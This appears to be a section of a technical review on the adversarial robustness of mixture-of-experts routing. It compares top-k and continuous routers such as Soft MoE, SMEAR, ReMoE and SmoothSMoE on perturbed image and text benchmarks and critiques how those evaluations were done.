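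All these papers test language models on Wikipedia text in which an attack has swapped random words. The table compares each method with its own baseline, either a standard top-2 model or GLaM, another mixture-of-experts design. The last column is the percentage by which the attack raised perplexity.

| Method | Baseline | Clean perplexity | Attacked perplexity | Rise under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
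| Adaptive clustering | Standard | 35.48 → 34.42 | 48.12 → 47.61 | 35.6% → 38.3% |
| Adaptive clustering | GLaM | 38.27 → 36.26 | 50.84 → 47.91 | 32.8% → 32.1% |
| Similarity-aware | Standard | 34.84 → 32.03 | 43.59 → 39.92 | 25.1% → 24.6% |
| Similarity-aware | GLaM | 39.10 → 34.92 | 49.75 → 43.72 | 27.2% → 25.2% |
| Momentum | Standard, medium | 35.55 → 33.46 | 44.19 → 42.33 | 24.3% → 26.5% |
| Momentum | Standard, large | 30.33 → 29.03 | 37.83 → 36.78 | 24.7% → 26.7% |
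| Momentum | GLaM | 37.71 → 35.29 | 47.61 → 43.64 | 26.3% → 23.7% |

On text, the methods mostly made the models better overall rather than more robust. The papers emphasise that every method lowered perplexity on the attacked text. But the increase in perplexity caused by the attack grew in three of the seven comparisons and shrank in four, and two of those four reductions were less than a point.

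The image results are more favourable. A variant of MomentumSMoE designed for robustness raised V-MoE's accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C from 46.98% to 48.82%, while clean ImageNet accuracy barely changed (73.16% to 73.20%). This narrowed the robustness gap from 26.2 to 24.4 points. A version of Nguyen and colleagues' router that takes token similarities from the attention layer narrowed the gap from 24.0 to 22.5 points.

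*Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* reports results under attack for Swin, a vision transformer, with top-2 routing. Under PGD, limited to pixel changes of 1/255, the ordinary model had 40.85% accuracy and the adaptive clustering model had 43.74%. Their clean accuracy differed by only 0.2 points, so the attack reduced accuracy by 2.7 points less in the adaptive clustering model. With top-1 routing, the reduction was 0.8 points smaller. PGD could miss errors beyond a routing boundary, but adaptive clustering also raised accuracy from 60.57% to 63.47% under SPSA, which estimates slopes from differences in the model's output and so can detect jumps in that output. However, SPSA did much less damage than PGD, and neither attack targeted the router.

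Steadier routing is probably not the main reason for these gains. Nielsen and colleagues also added their router to Soft MoE, a continuous design in which every expert contributes, and accuracy under SPSA rose by 4.0 points, more than in the top-2 model. Momentum raised Soft MoE's clean accuracy by about 2 points but V-MoE's by only 0.1. Soft MoE has no routing boundary, so fewer flips can't explain its improvement. Nielsen and colleagues also report "router stability", but this measures whether tokens that share an expert in one layer still share one in the next, not whether a perturbed token keeps its experts.

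### When routing collapses onto a few experts

A router can also become steady by accident, if it sends most inputs to the same few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues adversarially trained mixture-of-experts networks that were more accurate than dense ones under PGD and AutoPGD. The choice between two load-balancing losses strongly affected how many experts the router used. The entropy loss, Σᵢ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is expert i's average weight over a batch, is lowest when all the experts have equal weight, and it kept several of them in use. The switch loss is also meant to spread images evenly, but with it most images went to very few experts.

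The experts that were more robust on their own than the complete model came from these collapsed models. Pavlitska and colleagues found such experts in three of the five ResNet-18 model sizes they tested. Under PGD, these experts reached about 25% accuracy in the models with 4 and 16 experts and 22% in the one with 32, up to 7.5 points above the dense network.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this, since it would make the complete model, not the single experts, look more robust than it is. Choosing the best experts after seeing their test results does exaggerate their lead, but less so when several do well. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra adversarial training that overused experts receive. This fits the finding of Zhang, Cai and colleagues that robust routers are not enough when the experts remain vulnerable.

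Collapse is still a poor way to make a model robust. It causes few flips but leaves most of the model's parameters unused. On clean images, the learned router in the 32-expert model clearly beat every individual expert. Under attack, complete models trained with the entropy loss were more robust than those trained with the switch loss in nearly all configurations.

### The cost of making experts agree

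Flips would be harmless if the swapped experts produced the same output. RT-ER, the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, makes the second-ranked expert more robust but doesn't require its output to match the first's. Making all the experts identical would remove every jump, but a layer of 64 such experts could represent no more than a single expert can.

Much research on mixture-of-experts models tries to make experts less alike. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, argue that overlapping experts leave much of a model's capacity unused, and they penalise similarity between experts' internal activations on the same token. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) combines two losses, one that gives experts distinct types of token and one that makes the router favour some experts more clearly over others.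 It reports improvements of up to 23.79% over standard models.

Such methods may reduce the number of flips while making each one worse. If decisive routing halves the flip rate but specialisation doubles each jump, the average jump per input stays the same and the average squared jump doubles. Misrouting also does more harm when experts are highly specialised, as in the linear model of *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*.

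A training penalty could push experts toward similar outputs only where the router might switch between them. It would multiply ‖Eₖ(x) − Eₖ₊₁(x)‖², the squared difference between the outputs of the k-th and (k+1)-th ranked experts, by a factor that shrinks as the routing margin grows. A top-8 model would need to run a ninth expert during training, which would increase expert computation by one-eighth.

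But most tokens in such models are near a boundary, so the penalty would push experts to agree almost everywhere. In models with a few large experts, the margins should be wider, so the penalty could apply only near the boundaries. A swapped expert also tends to carry the most weight in these models, so they would benefit most from agreement at the boundary.

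## Replacing top-k by continuous routing

Steadier routers keep the routing boundary. A continuous router removes it, and can therefore also test whether the jump itself widens the robustness gap.

### Mixing tokens

Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, removed the jump by no longer assigning tokens to experts. In their design, Soft MoE, each expert processes one or more slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens in an image. If sᵢⱼ is the score of token i for slot j, the layer computes

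slotⱼ = Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ, where Dᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘⱼ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ E(slotⱼ), where Cᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ)

The weights D come from a softmax over tokens and combine the tokens into slots. The weights C come from a softmax over slots and give each token a weighted average of the experts' outputs. Every step is continuous. If a patch scores almost equally for two slots, raising one score by 0.02 changes each of these weights by at most 0.005, whichever slot has the higher score.

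An expert runs once per slot, so computation depends on the number of slots, not the number of experts. The L/16 model with 128 experts has 13.1 billion parameters, about 39 times as many as the dense L/16 model, but uses 10% less computation per image. The main drawback is the memory needed to hold the parameters.

Soft MoE also mixes every patch into every slot, so an attacker who alters one patch changes the input of every expert. This may matter little, because attention layers already spread changes between patches. But each expert has a fixed number of slots, so the layer needs no capacity limits. Other users' inputs therefore cannot push a token out of its expert, which rules out the attack of Hayes and colleagues.

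Soft MoE's routing weights can still change sharply when the input changes slightly. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues found that the softmax approaches a hard choice as the token vectors gain dimensions. They therefore scale the token and slot vectors to length 1 and multiply their dot products by a learned number. If that number is 1, all scores lie between −1 and 1, and no weight in a softmax can be more than about 7.4 times another. If it is 10, the ratio can reach several hundred million, and the router can switch almost as abruptly as top-k.

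A router can also avoid jumps by ignoring what the tokens contain. In one control experiment with 256 experts, the first patch always went to the first expert, the second patch to the second expert, and so on, so there was no routing boundary. With ten training images per class, this model reached 69.1% on ImageNet, compared with 74.8% for Soft MoE and 62.3% for a dense model. It therefore achieved more than half of Soft MoE's gain over the dense model without routing by content. Attacking such a model would help separate the effect of extra parameters from the effect of the router.

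### Merging experts

SMEAR, the method of *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023), averages the experts' parameters instead of their outputs, using softmax weights from the router, and runs only the resulting merged expert. A small change in the router's scores changes the merged parameters slightly, so the output does not jump.

A merged expert can behave unlike any of its source experts. For example, two experts might compute max(0, ax), one with a = 1 and the other with a = −1. For x = 1 they return 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. Merging them with equal weights gives a = 0, so the merged expert returns 0 for every input. SMEAR trains its experts for merging, which should make such cases less common, but a continuous path between two good experts can still pass through a bad one.

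SMEAR was almost as fast as discrete routing at inference, and it did 1.5% better than Soft MoE on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. These results are on unperturbed images, so they do not measure the robustness gap. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues point out that averaging can become a bottleneck when the experts are large, and that hardware handles it less efficiently because every input needs its own parameters.

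### Why these methods are hard to use for text generation

A language model generates text one token at a time, so each prediction can depend only on earlier tokens. In training, the model processes a whole passage at once and predicts all the next tokens in parallel. If it used Soft MoE, each slot would carry information from later tokens, including the one being predicted, and the model could learn to copy that token. This would not work when the model generates text, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

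Attention layers avoid this problem with a mask that hides later tokens. In Soft MoE, a mask would give each position its own version of every slot, averaged over the tokens up to that point, and the experts would have to process every version. For a passage of 1,000 tokens with 1,000 slots, that means up to a million expert runs instead of 1,000. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues point out that the mask must also avoid tying particular slots to particular positions, or each expert would train mainly on tokens from certain parts of the text. They left the problem to future work.

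SMEAR has the same difficulty when it builds one merged expert for a whole passage. Lory, an adaptation of SMEAR, can generate text, but it averaged 37.7% on seven language tasks in tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 39.7% for top-k routing and 40.0% for their own ReMoE.

### Letting experts in gradually

ReMoE and SmoothSMoE score each token separately, so they avoid the problem of later tokens.

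With ReMoE's ReLU gate, an expert starts or stops running when its weight is close to zero, so the switch hardly changes the output. Unlike top-k routing, ReMoE doesn't fix the number of experts per token. One token may use many experts, and a token whose scores are all negative uses none. To control the average number of experts per token, Wang and colleagues penalise the sum of the weights. After each training step, they multiply the penalty's strength by 1.2 if too many experts ran and divide it by 1.2 if too few did.

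Most experts run at the start of ReMoE's training. Tran Huu and colleagues say that training in this phase takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model, while Wang and colleagues call the extra time negligible. Both can be right, because each step in this phase takes a lot of compute but the phase lasted only about 100 of 60,000 steps.

SmoothSMoE, the method of Tran Huu and colleagues, keeps the top k experts and adds any others whose scores lie within ε of the k-th highest. Before normalising the weights, it multiplies the weight of each added expert i by

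s(u) = uᵃ / (uᵃ + (1 − u)ᵇ), where u = 1 − (z₍ₖ₎ − zᵢ)/ε

and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. An expert at the bottom of this band has u = 0 and no weight. At a tie, u = 1 and the added expert has its full weight, so it makes no difference which of the tied experts the router counts as the k-th.

The extra experts require more computation. Training shrinks ε when the average number of active experts is above a target, usually k + 0.5, and increases it when the average is below. The geometric theory, in which ties among three or more experts are rare, suggests that a narrow band usually adds few experts.

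The near-tie from earlier shows how the routers differ. Three experts return 3, 1 and −1 with scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and a perturbation raises the third score to 1.02. SmoothSMoE uses ε = 0.5 here, and the ReLU router uses the scores directly as weights.

| Router | Experts running | Output before | Output after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-2 | 1 and 2, then 1 and 3 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
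| ReLU | all three | 6.01 | 5.99 | 0.02 |
| SmoothSMoE | all three | 1.73 | 1.72 | 0.01 |

Both continuous routers make the tie harmless. For the ReLU router, a tie between two positive scores has no special significance.

SmoothSMoE, however, moves most of the change to the bottom tenth of the band. Tran Huu and colleagues used a = 1 and b = 50 in all their experiments. With these values, s rises from 5% to 95% between u = 0.02 and u = 0.10, so the added expert gains nearly all its weight there. In the example, raising the third score from 0.51 to 0.56 lowers the output from 2.46 to 1.97, almost as large a change as the original jump. Even raising it by 0.02, from 0.53 to 0.55, changes the output by 0.30.

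The layer must run every expert in the band, whatever its weight, so a gentler transition would take no more computation for the same ε. With a = b = 1, s rises evenly across the band, and a rise of 0.02 in the third score never changes the output by more than about 0.04. Tran Huu and colleagues chose their values because they gave consistent and effective smoothing in their experiments, but they do not report how the choice affects robustness.

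Language models with many small experts would leave even less room for a gradual transition. In OLMoE and Qwen3, 62 to 79% of routing decisions had a margin below 0.1. An ε of 0.1 would add at least one expert to each of these decisions, increasing expert computation by at least 8 to 10% on average. Even then, with a = 1 and b = 50, an added expert would gain most of its weight over a score increase of only 0.008. If a perturbation moved the scores by much more than that, the smoothed router would behave much like a discontinuous one.

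A router described as soft can still be discontinuous. *SoftMoE* (Zasada, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which shares only its name with the token-mixing design, computes continuous weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, then drops every weight below a threshold τ so that most experts need not run. When a weight passes the threshold, it goes from 0 to τ at once, so the output jumps by τ times the expert's output. The paper compares this step to a shifted ReLU, which would instead rise continuously from zero. A lower threshold makes the jump smaller but runs more experts. The method works for text generation and lets each layer learn how many experts it needs.

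### The test on damaged text

Tran Huu and colleagues also included ReMoE in their comparison of a top-2 language model with its smoothed version. All three models had 16 experts per layer and were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexities averaged over three training runs. The last column is the average attacked perplexity divided by the average clean perplexity.

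| Router | Clean | Attacked | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 1.244 |
| ReMoE | 35.35 | 44.00 | 1.245 |
| SmoothSMoE | 34.35 | 42.85 | 1.247 |

The attack raised perplexity by about the same proportion for all three routers. Proportional increases are the natural comparison because equal ones mean equal increases in loss. The attack added 0.218 to the top-2 model's loss, 0.219 to ReMoE's and 0.221 to SmoothSMoE's, and these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. On a second set of articles, the attack multiplied perplexity by between 1.249 and 1.256, and the increase was again smallest for top-2.

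ReMoE may be the more informative comparison, since its clean perplexity was almost the same as the top-2 model's. Its attacked perplexity was 0.18 lower but varied by 0.45 between runs, so the continuous router did not make the model noticeably more robust.

This test cannot settle the matter, however, because the attack replaces a random 2.5% of the words with "AAA", which is neither a small change nor an adversarial one. A replaced word gets a completely different vector, which may send it to different experts under any sensible router. A passage of 1,024 words, the longest the model can process, contains about 26 replacements. These may change the vectors of the surrounding words only slightly, and the routing boundary could matter for those words. But the attack does not search for words that are close to a boundary.

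The replaced words may also raise the perplexity directly. A language model is tested on how well it predicts the text, so if the evaluation scores every word, the model has to predict each "AAA" as well. If the 2.5% of words that were replaced account for the whole 0.218 increase in average loss, the loss rises by 8.7 per replaced word. That would happen if the model gave "AAA" a probability of about 1 in 220,000 where it appears, which is plausible for a rare word that does not fit. The nearly identical ratios would then mainly show that all three models give "AAA" similarly low probabilities. Scoring only the unaltered words would avoid this problem. Teo and Nguyen used the same kind of attack in their tests of momentum, so the same doubt applies to their results on text.

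### Smooth training with hard routing

Tran Huu and colleagues also trained a version that returned to hard routing. For the first 40 of 80 epochs, the model used an average of 2.5 experts per token, as SmoothSMoE does. They gradually lowered the target to 2 over the next 20 epochs, then trained with almost no smoothing for the last 20. At test time they used an ordinary top-2 router, so this annealed model has the same kind of routing boundary and jumps as the baseline.

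It reached a perplexity of 34.62 on clean text and 43.18 on attacked text. It therefore achieved 77% of SmoothSMoE's improvement over the baseline on clean text and 75% on attacked text, so most of the improvement did not depend on continuous routing at test time. Tran Huu and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes training easier, which fits these results. Zhao and colleagues' ProbMoE uses the same idea. It selects experts more flexibly during training and then switches to ordinary top-k routing.

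They found the same pattern in a 5.6-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its average score on ten benchmarks was 54.53 with top-2 routing, 55.07 with smoothing and 54.98 with annealing, so annealing kept 83% of the gain from smoothing. These benchmarks contain no deliberate perturbations.

The remaining quarter of the gain on WikiText-103 may not come from continuity, because SmoothSMoE runs 25% more experts at test time than the annealed model. Going from two to four experts lowered the top-k model's clean perplexity from 35.52 to 33.88, or by about 0.41 for each extra half expert, which is more than SmoothSMoE's lead of 0.27 over the annealed model.

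Tran Huu and colleagues checked for this effect with larger values of k, but only on clean text. SmoothSMoE with an average of 4.5 experts had a perplexity of 33.30, compared with 33.88 for top-4 and 33.41 for top-5. If adding half an expert gives half of the improvement from top-4 to top-5, the extra computation accounts for about 40% of SmoothSMoE's gain over top-4. On the second set of articles, the same calculation gives only 9%. Smoothing therefore seems to help more than the extra computation alone would, although results from the annealed model suggest that it helps mainly during training.

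Tran Huu and colleagues could have tested the jump itself more cleanly with two models they already had. To plot the output near a boundary, they copied the parameters of a trained top-4 image model into a smoothed version, so the two differed only in their routing. Attacking both and comparing the loss of accuracy would have shown how much the jumps affect that model's robustness. Testing several values of ε and a gentler transition would also have helped, since the perturbation may be too large for the smoothing to matter.

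### Images from an unfamiliar source

DomainBed tests distribution shift by training a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and testing it on a kind left out of training. Tran Huu and colleagues used a small vision transformer with six experts per layer and top-2 routing, and compared it with three alternatives. In expert choice routing, each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, which is also a discrete choice. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average is over five datasets.

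| Router | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-2 | 73.1 | 45.4 | 66.84 |
| Expert choice | 73.3 | 46.0 | 66.74 |
| Soft MoE | 69.1 | 46.4 | 65.66 |
| SmoothSMoE | 73.46 | 47.5 | 67.40 |

Soft MoE and SmoothSMoE are both continuous, but Soft MoE did worst and SmoothSMoE did best, so continuity alone cannot explain the ranking. Soft MoE may have had a disadvantage unrelated to continuity. All the experts started as copies of layers from a trained dense model, which had learned to process single patches. Soft MoE gave them mixtures of patches, and on most of the datasets it had only 5,000 training steps to adapt. It fell furthest behind on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles.

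About three quarters of SmoothSMoE's lead over top-2 came from one dataset, TerraIncognita, a set of wild animal photographs taken by cameras at different locations. On the other four datasets its average lead was 0.24 points. SmoothSMoE again ran more experts than the baseline, and most of the top-2 figures came from an earlier paper. The results also omit accuracy on familiar kinds of image, so it is unclear whether any router narrowed the robustness gap.

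### A soft-gated defence without a hard-gated control

Meymani and Razavi-Far make the most direct claim that soft routing protects against attack. Their December 2025 system consists of nine complete ResNet-18 image classifiers and a router that gives each a softmax weight. They first trained one classifier on clean images, four on images perturbed with PGD, and four on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. They then trained all nine together with the router on clean and attacked images, varying the strength of the attacks.

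The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. On a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.03 and PGD by up to 8/255 (about 0.031). PGD used 100 steps from each of three starting points. The last column shows the robustness gap under PGD in percentage points.

| Model | Routing | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | none | 92.35% | 40.97% | 37.07% | 55.3 |
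| ResNet-18, PGD training | none | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.05% | 29.9 |
| AdvMoE | hard | 88.27% | 40.88% | 42.47% | 45.8 |
| Synergy-of-experts | hard | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.03% | 19.7 |
| Soft-gated system | soft | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.20% | 27.0 |

The soft-gated system was the most accurate under both attacks. But synergy-of-experts, an earlier defence that sends each image to a single expert, had a much smaller robustness gap. Its accuracy was 2.2 points below the soft-gated system's under PGD and 9.5 points below it on clean images.

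The PGD figures also look too high. In the tests of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, PGD reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy to 0%, but the eight ordinarily trained networks here kept between 37% and 46%. In three of the five rows above, single-step FGSM did more damage than 100 steps of PGD, even though PGD had a slightly higher perturbation limit. The FGSM perturbation was within that limit, so PGD failed to find the worst case. For the ResNet-18 trained with PGD, the PGD figure overstated robustness by at least 16 points.

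One possible explanation is the preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.2. If the attack limited changes after this division, 8/255 would correspond to only about 1.6/255 in the original image. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, because accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger and the attacks use gradients from the whole system. But their "adaptive" attack is designed for models with random behaviour, and their model is deterministic, so the attack amounts to ordinary PGD. They did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

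AdvMoE was probably a weak baseline in these tests. Zhang, Cai and colleagues reported 80.15% accuracy for it on clean images and 51.83% under PGD. The version reproduced for these tests was 8 points more accurate on clean images and 9 points less accurate under attack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its accuracy was 42.7% after 50 steps of PGD and 8.1% after 100 steps from three starting points. Hard routing might have made the shorter attack less effective, but the same change in the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.5 points, so an error in the test is also possible.

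Meymani and Razavi-Far did not test a hard-routed version of their system. They argue that soft gating, joint training and varied attacks depend on each other, and that testing every combination would require too much retraining. But they could test hard routing without retraining by having the trained system use only the classifier with the highest weight at test time. If its robustness gap stayed the same, soft gating would matter little at test time.

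Another control would replace the router with fixed, equal weights. An average of nine classifiers trained against different attacks may be robust even without a learned router, because a perturbation has to cause errors in several of them at once. The soft-gated system also does about nine times as much computation as a single ResNet-18, whereas AdvMoE runs half of each layer's channels.

### The missing comparison under PGD

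Apparently, no one has published a PGD comparison of soft and top-k routing in models with matched training. The closest is the two-expert V-MoE of Puigcerver and colleagues, which had no routing boundary but also had far fewer parameters than their top-k models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested their defence with one and two selected experts, but used hard selection in both cases. Nielsen and colleagues attacked a top-2 model and a Soft MoE model, but compared each with a modified version of itself.

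Teo and Nguyen's V-MoE and Soft MoE baselines might also have allowed a comparison of top-k and continuous routing. The two models had similar accuracy on clean ImageNet images (73.2% and 73.5%), so a difference in the robustness gap would have been easy to interpret. However, Teo and Nguyen reported results on corrupted images only for V-MoE.

Even with matched training, a comparison based on PGD alone would not be fair, because PGD's gradient passes through every expert in a soft mixture but only the selected ones in a top-k model. If the two models were equally vulnerable, PGD would tend to find more errors in the soft one and make top-k routing look safer than it is. A fair comparison would also need gradient-free attacks and attacks on the router.

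ReMoE and SmoothSMoE are continuous but share part of this problem. An expert with a negative score in ReMoE, or with a score below the band in SmoothSMoE, has zero weight and contributes nothing to the gradient. PGD therefore cannot account for that expert until a step happens to activate it.
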